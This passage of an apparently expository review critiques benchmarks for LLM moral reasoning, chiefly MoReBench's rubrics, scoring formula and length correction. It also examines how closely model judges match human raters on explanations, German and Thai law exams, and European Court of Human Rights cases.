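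Fourteen models, required to reason within a given theory, averaged 65.9 for Kant, 64.8 for Bentham, 62.6 for Scanlon, 58.0 for Aristotle and 56.7 for Gauthier. Chiu and colleagues conclude that models favor Kant and Bentham. But each theory has its own dilemmas and rubrics, and the statistical test treated the models, not the dilemmas, as the sample. Gauthier's average may be lower because the rubrics for its 30 dilemmas were stricter. Using the same dilemmas for all five theories would remove part of this problem.

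### From criteria to a score

A small rubric for Ana's case shows how the scoring works.

| Criterion | Weight | The answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that the friend relied on the promise | +3 | Does so | 3 of 3 |
| Explains why a concert is too weak an excuse | +2 | Doesn't | 0 of 2 |
| Suggests how to make amends | +1 | Does so | 1 of 1 |
| Advises Ana to lie about why she cancelled | −2 | Doesn't | 2 of 2 |

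The answer earns 6 of 8 points, or 75 out of 100. In general,

$$s = 100\times\frac{\sum_j |p_j|\,c_j}{\sum_j |p_j|}$$

where $p_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets a positive criterion or avoids a negative one, and 0 otherwise.

The formula printed in the paper looks different:

$$s = \frac{\sum_j \text{sgn}(p_j)\, r_j\, p_j}{\sum_j |p_j|}, \qquad r_j \in \{-1, 1\}$$

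Multiplying a weight by its sign makes it positive, so if $r_j = 1$ means that the answer does what the criterion describes, advising Ana to lie would raise the score. If $r_j = 1$ means that the answer does the right thing, the score runs from −1 to 1, and Ana's answer gets (3 − 2 + 1 + 2)/8 = 0.5. Neither reading fits the paper's description, in which the worst possible answer gets 0 and a perfect one gets 100.

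The appendix on the metric explains only the denominator, but the published results show that the models' scores are shares of the total weight, as in the first formula. GPT-5 satisfied about 59% of the criteria and scored 61.3, whereas it would have scored about 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The denominator is a deliberate change from HealthBench, a benchmark for medical answers, which divides by the positive weights alone and raises negative scores to zero. Under HealthBench's method, an answer that met none of Ana's positive criteria would get zero whether or not it also told her to lie. MoReBench gives that answer 25 if it doesn't recommend lying and 0 if it does.

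The drawback is that a model would score about 10 for submitting only blank responses, because negative criteria carry about 10% of the weight across the benchmark.

### The length correction

A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. Chiu and colleagues therefore report a second score, MoReBench-Hard, which also aims to reward efficient reasoning:

$$s_{\text{hard}} = s \times \frac{1000}{\ell}$$

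Here $s$ is a model's average score and $\ell$ is the average length of its texts in characters, so the result is points per thousand characters. The table shows five of the 14 models tested, all from 2025 and since replaced. The scores are for thinking traces, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer.

| Model | Score | Average length | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 70.3 | 3,691 | 19.0 |
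| DeepSeek R1 | 64.5 | 2,228 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.3 | 3,895 | 15.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50.9 | 1,272 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.1 | 2,705 | 13.3 |

The length correction moves Claude Opus 4.1 from tenth place to first. The six models with the shortest traces rank first to sixth, in order of length. This is expected because the longest average trace is about four times as long as the shortest, while the highest score is only about twice the lowest. Even with a perfect score, a trace longer than 2,500 characters could not beat Claude's corrected score of 40.0.

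Dividing the score by length penalizes useful words as heavily as padding. If a 1,000-character answer scores 60, doubling its length to add every missing consideration would raise its score to 100 but lower its length-corrected score from 60 to 50. The correction also strongly favors very short texts. A model that answered every dilemma with one 100-character sentence, and earned only the 10 points for avoiding faults, would get a corrected score of about 100.

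The lengths of the thinking traces aren't comparable either, because for most closed models the trace is a summary that the developer's system generates. Its length is therefore weak evidence of how efficiently the model reasoned. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked last of the 14 models on its summarized traces but fifth on its final answers, with a score of 74.3. The final answers are also what users read, and all 14 models scored between 63.4 and 77.6 on them.

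A simpler way to control for length is to ask every model for the same length. Chiu and colleagues did this when they tested their judge, asking for about 500 words.

### Checks on the judge and the rubrics

The researchers tested possible model judges against marks from two experts, who independently marked three models' answers to 100 dilemmas, which gave 7,176 decisions. They randomly took one of the two experts' marks as correct and computed each judge's F1, which combines precision and recall as in ROUGE, averaged over "met" and "not met". They reported each judge's lowest F1 among five subsets of the data, one for each of the three models and one for each of the two types of dilemma.

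Most of the judges had a lowest F1 of about 74 to 77 out of 100. GPT-5 did best, at 77.5, but cost $156 to run. The researchers chose gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, which reached 76.3 for $1.91. The other expert's marks reached 72.9, so on this test gpt-oss-120b can substitute for one expert at least as well as another expert can.

How well the experts agreed is less clear. Chiu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.75 and call it excellent, but their full results give an overall F1 of 74.9 between the two experts. If two raters say "met" equally often, the two statistics have a fixed relation:

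$$F_1 = \frac{1+\kappa}{2}$$

A kappa of 0.75 would give an F1 of 87.5, and an F1 of 74.9 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.50. One rater saying "met" more often than the other can't explain a gap this large, so the kappa of 0.75 and the F1 of 74.9 must come from different labels or calculations. If the F1 of 74.9 is right, experts agree only moderately about whether a text meets a criterion, even though the experts who wrote the criteria had to make them objective.

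The researchers also tested the rubrics on essays. Six experts each wrote essays of about 500 words at low, medium and high quality for some of 30 dilemmas, arguing for a randomly assigned conclusion. Scores differed significantly between the three levels. *Notes on MoReBench*, a reader's commentary on the forum LessWrong, adds that the rubrics have trouble telling medium from high quality.

Part of this test was easy because the instructions told experts to write the low-quality essays like an average middle schooler, ignoring important considerations and missing the perspectives of many people affected. A checklist of considerations will give such essays low scores. A harder test would use essays that mention the same considerations but differ in how well they weigh them.

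Five other experts then wrote high-quality essays for the opposite conclusions, which is the test of neutrality suggested earlier for Ana's case. The original essays averaged 0.53 and the opposing ones 0.55, a nonsignificant difference (t(58) = −0.59, p = 0.56). Chiu and colleagues conclude that the rubrics don't favor one line of reasoning over another.

That conclusion is too strong. A difference of 0.02 with a t of −0.59 implies a standard error of about 0.034, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.09 to 0.05. If these scores are shares of weight like the models' scores, the result is compatible with one group scoring up to nine points out of 100 higher than the other.

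The design has a more serious problem, which adding cases wouldn't fix. Suppose every rubric gives 20 extra points to one of the two conclusions. Because the researchers assigned the conclusions at random, about half of the favored essays would end up in each group, and the two averages would still be nearly equal. The bias would show up only within each dilemma, as a large gap between the two opposing essays. To detect it, the researchers would have to compare those gaps with the gaps between essays that argue for the same conclusion.

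### Were the rubrics too narrow?

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) attributes the low scores on MoReBench mostly to how the benchmark elicits answers and how experts worded the criteria. In the paper's first experiment, seven models did the experts' task, writing rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas. MoReBench's judge then decided whether each expert criterion made the same point as any item in the model's rubric.

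| Model | Expert content in the model's rubric | Score of the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models can identify most of the considerations that experts do, but don't put all of them into an ordinary answer. They shouldn't be expected to, since good advice includes only some of the relevant considerations. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the model-written rubrics, because they get no credit for not mentioning a fault.

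Oddly, Mistral 7B, a small and long-outdated model, captured more of the experts' content than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Perhaps small models can identify the relevant considerations, but the check may also be easy to pass, because the judge only has to find one item on a long list that makes "the same underlying evaluative point".

Scoring a generic list would help to distinguish these explanations. The list might include considering the effects on everyone involved, considering duties and promises, admitting uncertainty, weighing competing values, reaching a clear conclusion, and avoiding harmful advice. A lenient judge could match many of the climbing criteria to it, for example by counting the loss of the grant money as an effect on someone involved. If the same list captured 75% of the expert content in every dilemma, a capture rate of 89% would be weak evidence that a model understood the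 particular case, whereas it would be impressive if the list captured only 30%.

Zhu and Lazar do not report this control or the capture rate for a mismatched rubric, such as a model's list for the chess academy compared with the experts' list for the mountain. Such a baseline is worth having because matched and mismatched explanations had almost the same word overlap in Zhan and colleagues' study of emotions.

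In their second experiment, they looked for points that appeared in only one of the two rubrics. Across 11 models and the 100 dilemmas with the most candidates for expert-only points, they counted 5,748 model-only points and 2,542 expert-only ones. But 45% of the model-only points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as giving a balanced account of the dilemma or suggesting steps to take. Consequences, harms and benefits made up 36% of the expert-only points and 15% of the model-only ones.

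The expert's rubric and GPT-5.4's differ, for example, on a dilemma in which a music journalist has to decide whether to write an anniversary piece about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. Only the expert's rubric includes the points that the other members may be blameless and that another journalist may write the piece anyway. GPT-5.4's rubric leaves these out but includes two points the expert's lacks, the journalist's bias as a lifelong fan and the option of consulting an editor. Both lists contain good points, which supports the claim that a single rubric never covers everything.

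#### The rewritten criteria

MoReBench instructs its rubric writers to write criteria that most good answers would meet, not ones that are specific to a single line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas against this rule and rewrote those that failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted or replaced each rewrite. The two models changed 5,043 criteria, or 44%. With the revised criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

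| Model | Original criteria | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 91.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.7 | 89.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.4 | 84.2 |

Some of the original criteria were too narrow. In a dilemma about refusing medication, one criterion required the answer to explain that refusing "leaves your therapist with an unclear path forward", which many sensible answers would leave out. The climbing rubric gives two points for identifying Alex as the strongest climber, although the story only calls him the most reliable. In Ana's case, a criterion like "Notes that the friend may have turned down another helper" would also be too narrow, because the point is good but not necessary for a good answer.

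The expert essays also support Zhu and Lazar's claim that without a human comparison, nobody can tell whether matching 60% of a rubric is good or bad. The tests of MoReBench provide a rough comparison. If the essays' averages of 0.53 and 0.55 are shares of weight, as the models' scores are, experts who were trying to write like trained philosophers earned only about 54 points out of 100. The models' final answers averaged 72.3. Some of that lead comes from length, but Claude Opus 4.1 scored 65.5 with answers of about 2,300 characters, shorter than a typical 500-word essay.

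If the researchers instead scored the essays with the formula as printed, using scores from −1 to 1, the experts earned about 77 points, close to the best models. Neither comparison is exact, because the essays cover only 30 dilemmas. Either way, a score of 70 is weak evidence about whether a model reasons worse than an expert, because experts don't get near 100 on each other's rubrics either.

The rewrite has its own problems. Another criterion in the medication dilemma covered the bad precedent of habitually ignoring a therapist's advice. The new version tests whether the answer addresses the significance of the therapist's recommendation and considers the user's reasons for hesitating. That is practically the question the user asked, so almost any answer will pass. It also combines two points, although each criterion should test only one.

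MoReBench also instructed experts to make each criterion "highly specific to the moral case", but the prompt GPT-5.4 used to check the criteria included the demand for generality and omitted this one. The 44% figure also depends on the judge. When GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 all checked a sample of the expert criteria, GPT-5.4 was the strictest, and all three judged only 23.8% of them too narrow. The share was 5.8% for model-written criteria, so the experts wrote narrower criteria by this standard, though only models applied it.

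Expert and model criteria that make roughly the same point can also differ in how much they require. Zhu and Lazar paired such criteria and checked them on the same answers, which met the expert version in 81.4% of pairs and the model version in 89.4%. In a dilemma about taking a German shepherd to college, the expert criterion is whether the answer "honestly assesses" if a dorm room is suitable for the dog, and the model criterion is whether it "considers" this. In another dilemma, the expert criterion requires the answer to consider the legal risks and explain how they affect the reasoning, while the model criterion only requires it to acknowledge them. Zhu and Lazar treat the additional requirements as faults in how the criteria were constructed. "Honestly" is hard to judge, but an answer that doesn't explain how a risk affects the reasoning has only listed the risk.

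#### Did the rewrite remove useful differences?

A criterion is useful for comparing answers only if good answers meet it more often than ordinary ones. The average score on the changed criteria rose from 58.5 to 96.3 for three large models and from 54.1 to 94.4 for two small ones. If 96% of answers meet a criterion, it can lower the scores of only the other 4%, no matter how well its wording follows the rules.

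The original rubrics didn't separate the models well either. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 3.3 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with the original rubrics and 1.2 points below with the rewritten ones. It scored above Gemini 3 Flash with both. The rewrite hardly changed the order of the 13 models, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between the scores before and after.

Either a model with four billion parameters reasons about ethics almost as well as Claude Opus 4.6, or neither set of criteria captures the difference. Zhu and Lazar lean towards the first explanation and suggest that small models already have enough moral knowledge for these cases. They may be right about knowledge, but a model earns the same points for mentioning the right consideration whether or not it uses it sensibly. The scores would therefore look much the same even if the small model were much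 worse at using what it knows.

Rescoring the experts' essays with the rewritten criteria could answer part of this question. If the scores of the high-quality essays rise more than those of the low-quality ones, the original wording was just preventing good answers from scoring well. If all the essays rise to about 90, the rewrite removed what distinguished good answers from ordinary ones. Zhu and Lazar do not report this test, although it needs no new moral judgments from experts, only another run of the judge on existing essays.

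### A rubric for any explanation

Writing separate criteria for every dilemma is expensive, and the result depends heavily on who writes them. A general rubric avoids both problems. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) presents a rubric for explanations of any kind, tested on 26,000 explanations that people and six models (now outdated) had written for multiple-choice answers. The four tasks were commonsense reasoning, logical fallacies, reading comprehension and essay grading, so the test did not include moral explanations.

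The rubric sorts explanations into three nested types, and each type has requirements for quality.

| Type | Must contain | Is good if it also has |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary | A choice and a reason for it | Correct grammar, suitable words, cohesion, conciseness, appropriateness and coherence |
| Justification | All of the above, plus evidence | Plausible evidence |
| Argument | All of the above, plus emotional appeals and qualifiers | A clear stance |

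An evaluator works down the table and stops at the first failure. Ana's good rationale gives a reason (a concert is not an emergency, so it doesn't release her from her promise) and evidence (the friend planned the move around that promise), so it should count as a good justification. The fluent, empty one has a choice and something where the reason should be, but no evidence. It could be a commentary at most, and probably a bad one, since it repeats itself. The general rubric therefore separates these two texts even though it has no criteria specific to promises.

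The rubric handles invented facts less well. Suppose a rationale condemns Ana because her friend cried among her boxes until midnight, but nobody cries in the story. The crying is plausible and the stance is clear, so the rationale could still be rated as the highest type. A reader would notice the error only by checking the rationale against the story.

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues report that their two human evaluators had an agreement score of 0.86 on the type of explanation and 0.88 on the finer labels. The researchers designed their own agreement measure for nested labels, so these scores aren't comparable with MoReBench's kappa. Agreement was also easier because most explanations fell into the same type, justification.

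When the models' explanations were bad, it was nearly always because they weren't concise, for example because they repeated details from the question, whereas human writers' bad explanations mostly had poor coherence. MoReBench can reward the same repetition, as when it gives points for identifying Alex as the strongest climber. A conciseness criterion also handles padding better than dividing the score by length, because an evaluator can judge whether the extra words add anything.

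The rubric wouldn't help much in choosing between two competent moral explanations. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues say that their approach doesn't directly assess the quality of the reasoning, since a poor explanation may result from poor communication. Conversely, a tidy and well-evidenced explanation could still rest on a bad premise, such as that promises to friends don't count.

### What checklists miss

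Criteria written for a particular case test some of the content, but a checklist scores each criterion separately and adds up the results. Suppose an answer to the climbing dilemma discusses every consideration on the list, then recommends pushing on because the team's reputation matters more than Alex's life. It could earn all 51 points. The rubric requires the answer to weigh at least two values, but no criterion tests whether the weighing is defensible. This omission helps keep the rubric neutral between the two conclusions, but it also leaves much of what people mean by good moral judgment unmeasured.

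In the climbing rubric, the seven criteria for logical process all concern particular points, such as lost grant money, damaged reputations or the burden of caring for Alex. None covers how to weigh these points together, although the dimension's name suggests that some should. On average, the models' thinking traces satisfied 47.9% of the logical criteria and 81.1% of the harmless ones. (The paper's prose gives lower averages that don't match its table.) Scale AI, the company where some of the benchmark's researchers worked, presents this gap as evidence that models are safe but reason poorly. But both harmless criteria in the climbing rubric have negative weights, so an empty response would satisfy them. If other rubrics are similar, much of the gap reflects the difference between avoiding a few named faults and mentioning a list of particular points.

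Rubrics can also miss irrelevant material. The instructions to experts say that a good answer doesn't highlight morally irrelevant facts, but a criterion can only penalize a distraction that its author foresaw. A long paragraph about the history of Himalayan climbing wouldn't lower an answer's main score on MoReBench. This is a serious omission, because irrelevant details were a likely reason why several models fell behind laypeople in Kilov and colleagues' experiment.

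Coherence is easier to add, because a criterion can refer to the whole text. The climbing rubric has two such criteria, one for whether the reasoning justifies the conclusion and one for whether the conclusion fits the values in the analysis. In Zhu and Lazar's comparison, 816 of the model-only points were about connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, compared with 102 of the expert-only points. But they concede that the current method can't test whether a recommendation follows from the reasons. To decide that, a judge has to understand the argument, which is harder than checking whether an answer mentions grant money.

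The weights also limit how much such a criterion can affect the score. Suppose someone took a perfect answer that argues for turning back and changed only its last sentence, to recommend pushing on. A careful judge would mark it down on both coherence criteria, which are worth 3 and 2 points. The answer would keep the other 46 of its 51 points and score 90 out of 100.

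## How closely model judges match human raters

A model judge can easily check whether an answer mentions grant money. Researchers also use model judges to score clarity, relevance and soundness, and those scores are useful only if they resemble the ones careful people would give.

### Forms of model judging

The simplest judge outputs a single score, such as 4 out of 5. Single scores are easy to average, but a 4 from a lenient judge may mean the same as a 2 from a strict one.

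In a pairwise choice, the judge picks the better of two rationales. The judge's leniency no longer matters, but the choice doesn't show whether both rationales are bad, and the order of the two texts can affect the result. Comparing every pair among ten rationales also takes 45 calls to the model.

With a rubric, a model judge answers yes or no for each criterion. On MoReBench, the judge matched one expert's marks at least as well as another expert did.

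Researchers train a scorer by collecting human marks for many texts and adjusting a model's parameters until its output is close to those marks. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) built one for moral reasoning in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*. They split the reasoning into two steps: the writer turns an abstract value, such as loyalty, into a rule for the case, such as "Help the friend who is counting on you", and then argues that an action satisfies or breaks the rule. GPT-4o and a smaller version of it wrote the scenarios and the reasoning, including plausible arguments for the wrong answer at the second step. Annotators, all graduate students or above, marked the derivation of the rule from 1 to 4, or as not applicable, and its application as correct or incorrect. Agreement between annotators, measured by alpha, was 0.68 for the derivation and 0.70 for the application, which is high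 for moral text.

The researchers trained scorers of seven sizes and chose one with three billion parameters. On each step, it matched the human label for 75% of the test texts, but only after the researchers had reduced the five labels for the derivation to pass or fail. With the original five labels, no scorer matched more than 34%. The published accuracies are all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests a test set of about 80 texts, so the chosen scorer's true accuracy could plausibly be from 65% to 83%.

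Galatolo and colleagues then used the scorer to grade other models' reasoning, and it passed 98% of Gemma 3 12B's rule applications. A scorer that made mistakes equally often on good and bad reasoning would pass only about 75% of a model's texts, even if all of them were good. Either this scorer's mistakes are mostly cases of passing bad reasoning, or it works differently on other models' texts than on the test set.

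### Which aspects judges match

The largest of the older tests, *ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024), covers explanations with no moral content. It contains 3,500 explanations of answers to commonsense questions, such as why a man with mosquito bites is more likely to have gone camping than to have slept on his couch. Five crowdworkers rated each explanation on eight aspects. The table shows how well the crowdworkers agreed with each other and how closely GPT-4o, a leading judge at the time, matched the majority rating.

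| Aspect | Agreement among people (alpha) | GPT-4o's correlation with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer the explanation supports | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Whether it contrasts the possible answers | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Overall quality | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Amount of new information | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Unnecessary information | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Factual truth | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Good writing | 0.37 | 0.61 |

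GPT-4o generally matched human raters best on the aspects they agreed about most, and the rank correlation between the two columns is 0.88. The clear exception is unnecessary information, which in a moral explanation covers padding and facts with no bearing on the case. People agreed about it as much as they did about new information, but GPT-4o matched them much less closely on it, and the best of the 13 models tested reached only 0.54.

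Brassard and colleagues also replaced one of the five raters, chosen at random, with a model. With GPT-4o, the average alpha rose slightly, from 0.570 to 0.587. This is a lenient test, because six of the ten pairs among five raters still consist of two people. When they added a model as an extra rater to two people, the majority vote correlated with the original majority at 0.83, compared with 0.89 for three people. That comparison favors people, since the third person's vote also counted towards the original majority. They advise against replacing human raters completely and recommend using models for development and filtering, and people for the final evaluation.

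The choice of scale can also make a judge look better or worse. In *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rate 300 human-written explanations for informativeness and clarity from 1 to 7. A third of the explanations covered why a social media post was implicitly hateful, and these were the closest in the study to moral rationales. The researchers first used crowdworkers as the human comparison, but agreement among them was low (alpha = 0.14), so they trained research assistants, who reached 0.72. GPT-3.5 would have looked much worse against the crowdworkers' ratings.

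GPT-3.5's F1 against the assistants' ratings was 0.36 to 0.58 on the full seven-level scale, and 0.85 to 1.00 when the researchers reduced the scale to "low" and "high". Huang and colleagues conclude that the model matches people better on coarse scales. Their comparison with a baseline that always gives the most common label suggests a different interpretation for the hateful posts.

| Scale | Informativeness: GPT-3.5 | Informativeness: baseline | Clarity: GPT-3.5 | Clarity: baseline |
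|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Three levels | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Seven levels | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.23 |

Almost all of these explanations counted as "high", so a program that always output "high" would have done as well as GPT-3.5 on the two-level scale. GPT-3.5 clearly beat this baseline only on the finer scales, where it was also wrong more often.

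In pairwise choices, GPT-3.5 did about as well as people at picking the explanation that had earlier been rated higher. People's F1 was 4.6 points higher for informativeness, and GPT-3.5's was 3.1 points higher for clarity. But on the informativeness of explanations about hateful posts, GPT-3.5's F1 was below 0.40 even when the ratings were three points apart. Adding a similar, already rated explanation to the prompt helped with some pairwise choices but hurt the scoring of single explanations.

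### Legal reasoning

Legal explanations are closer to moral ones, since they also argue that something is required, permitted or forbidden. Legal experts mark them against known standards, such as statutes and model answers, so a researcher can test a model judge on normative reasoning without first settling what counts as good.

The most favorable result comes from German law exams, in which students apply each element of a legal rule to the facts of a case. For *BenGER* (2026), Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues had three reviewers mark each of 45 solutions without knowing who had written it. A third of the solutions came from people working alone, a third from people using AI, and a third from models. The main model judge, GPT-5.4-mini, used the same rubric as the reviewers and also had a reference solution.

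The judge's marks correlated with the reviewers' average at 0.76, and the kappa for pass or fail was 0.60. On a 100-point scale, its marks were typically 10.8 points away from the reviewers' average but neither higher nor lower overall. The reviewers' highest and lowest marks for the same solution were 23.9 points apart on average. The reliability of their average was 0.84. In classical test theory, this means that another reviewer's marks would correlate with the average at about 0.73, so the judge did about as well as another person would.

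A stricter test removes one reviewer at a time and checks whether the judge can take that reviewer's place, with a small allowance for the judge's lower cost. A judge passes if it succeeds for at least half of the reviewers. On human-written solutions, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each succeeded for three of the five reviewers, and the other four judges did not pass. With only five reviewers, the 95% interval for GPT-5.4-mini's share of successes runs from 0.15 to 0.95. Nagl and colleagues therefore call the result promising but not established.

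On solutions written by models, GPT-5.4-mini's correlation fell to 0.64, and it did not pass the test for any reviewer. The other five judges also did worse. The test is harder to pass with only 15 such solutions, but anyone evaluating AI explanations needs a judge that works on text written by models.

The task may also be unusually easy to mark automatically. METEOR, which mostly counts shared words, correlated with the reviewers' average at about 0.72, almost as well as the judge. German exam solutions follow a fixed structure and cite the same statutes, so good solutions resemble the reference. Moral rationales don't follow a template, and word-overlap scores did much worse on them.

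In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) found much lower agreement on a different task. Two algorithms and a legal expert each read ten European Court of Human Rights cases and picked out the passages that supported finding a violation. Another expert then judged whether each set of passages supported that outcome and was sufficient to reach it. Three open-weight models answered the same two questions with three prompts, and their kappas with the expert ranged from −0.23 to 0.40. Only two of the 18 confidence intervals were entirely above zero.

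This result is weak evidence about written explanations. It depends on one expert's view of 30 sets of passages, the judge models were already old at the time, and many of the algorithms' passages were fragments such as "stated that, based". It does show that a small test can establish little, since the best kappa, 0.40, has an interval from 0.05 to 0.71, which runs from near chance to good agreement.

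### Why agreement among judges is not validity

Researchers often support a judge's marks by showing that they are stable or that several judges agree. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, checked both kinds of evidence against human marks for 300 answers to questions about facts, mathematics, reasoning and other subjects. Two small open-weight judges marked each answer three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same mark every time for 97.3% of the answers and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%, but their correlations with the average human mark were only 0.28 and 0.34. The two judges' marks correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.53.

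Noise in the human marks can't explain this gap, because the nine annotators' marks had an average pairwise correlation of 0.97. Both judges did best on factual questions (0.59 and 0.68) and poorly on reasoning (0.08 and 0.13). The judges were small, outdated models, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones, but any judge can give consistent marks that are wrong.

Judges can agree because they recognize the same quality or make the same mistakes. In this invented example, three judges score four rationales for Ana's case, and all three tend to score solemn language higher.

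| Rationale | Human mark | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good reasons, plain language | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Good reasons, solemn language | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Poor reasons, plain language | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Poor reasons, solemn language | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

The three judges' marks correlate with each other at 0.82 on average, but their correlations with the human marks are 0, −0.30 and 0.45. Averaging their marks doesn't help. The average correlates with the human marks at 0.04, because averaging cancels out only the errors that the judges don't share.

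In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave three examiners and 26 model judges the same 15 Thai bar exam essays, official grading rules and reference answers. Agreement among a panel of three leading model judges had an alpha of 0.77 (95% interval 0.54 to 0.91), compared with 0.36 among the examiners (−0.09 to 0.71).

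Both groups had an alpha of 0.75 on the ten essays about two of the three questions. The difference came from the remaining question, mainly from three essays that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. The grading rules don't cover this situation. The table gives the marks out of ten.

| Essay | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
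|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

All six noticed the missing citation but disagreed about how serious it was. If Examiner A is right, the three judges overrated these essays by 4.6 points on average, even though they never differed from each other by more than 1.5. In the full panel of 26 judges, 22 gave average marks in or near the range of Examiners B and C, and three fell between that range and Examiner A's marks. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to Examiner A, with an average of 2.3, but not consistently.

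Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that model judges reproduce the majority reading and miss the minority one. With only three essays and one dissenting examiner, it is impossible to tell whether that holds in general or Examiner A was unusually strict. But a researcher who saw only the judges' marks would not have known that qualified examiners disagreed about these essays.

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 assess 22 recent freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) compared the assessments with the Court's own reasoning. They marked how concise each assessment was and how fully it covered four steps: whether the state had interfered with free expression, whether the interference was lawful, whether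 it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society.

| | How fully it covers the steps | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among students (alpha) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Agreement among judges (alpha) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Each judge's correlation with the students' average | 0.16 to 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.28 |

Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not valid. They attribute the students' low alpha to marks clustering at 4 and 5, since the students were within one point of each other in 87% of cases. This explanation is reasonable, but the clustering also lowers the judges' correlations with the students.

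A rough calculation shows how much. If 0.09 is the reliability of one student's marks, the reliability of the average of three is

$$\frac{3 \times 0.09}{1 + 2 \times 0.09} \approx 0.23$$

Even a perfect judge would correlate with the students' average mark at only about √0.23, or 0.48. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is about 70% of that maximum, and Claude Opus 4.7's 0.16 is about a third. The students' marks are too noisy to show how good the judges are, so the low correlations are weak evidence that the judges are bad.

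The study's results in favor of the judges are also weaker than they look. The judges agreed with the students 96–98% of the time on whether each step was present, but the steps were almost always present, so answering "yes" every time would have agreed about as often. Students and judges also ranked GPT-5.4's three prompts in the same order, but that would happen by chance one time in six.

The students found the most serious shortcomings in the last step, which weighs the restriction against freedom of expression. Under two of the three prompts, the model judges instead gave their lowest marks to the step on whether the restriction has a legitimate aim. Raina and colleagues report that the model judges rated the weighing step too highly. In one case, the Court accepted a limit on photocopies sent to prisoners because guards could not realistically check them all, and GPT-5.4's assessments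 missed this practical point.

### From law to ethics

Legal and moral explanations both apply general standards to particular facts and weigh competing considerations, so a model judge that can't do this in law is unlikely to do it in ethics. Success in law is weaker evidence about ethics, because the judges in the German, Thai and freedom-of-expression studies all had a reference solution, a model answer or the Court's own reasoning to compare with. Raina and colleagues also cite a study of Greek bar exams in which judges matched experts only when given rubrics based on passages that experts had marked. A moral question such as whether Ana should have gone to the concert has no court ruling or official list of reasons to compare with.

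The parts of these studies closest to ethics are the Thai essays that the grading rules didn't cover and the weighing step in the freedom-of-expression cases. On the essays, the model judges mostly agreed with one of two expert readings, and they were too generous on the weighing step. A model judge could therefore agree well with legal experts overall but poorly on the questions that matter most in ethics.

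Galatolo and colleagues tested 18 ordinary open-weight models as judges of moral reasoning, using the texts and human marks they had collected for their scorer. They gave each model five worked examples and asked it to mark the reasoning on the same scales the human annotators had used.

| Task for the judge | Best accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Mark how well a rule follows from a value (five labels) | 41.6% | 20% |
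| Decide whether an argument applies the rule correctly (two labels) | 70.7% | 50% |

A model with only one billion parameters reached 34% on five labels, which makes even the best result less impressive. The annotators agreed fairly well with each other, so noise in their marks is unlikely to explain all of the judges' errors. Current judges would probably do better, because all the judges tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers left out closed models and models that reason at length before they answer.

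The test also covers only part of what makes a moral rationale good. When a judge decides whether an argument applies a rule correctly, it takes the rule as given. In Ana's case, it might have to decide whether going to the concert breaks the rule "Help the friend who is counting on you", but not whether the rule is good or whether an emergency would override it. MoReBench's judge test, which also used moral answers, has a similar limit, because most of its criteria check whether an answer makes a particular point.

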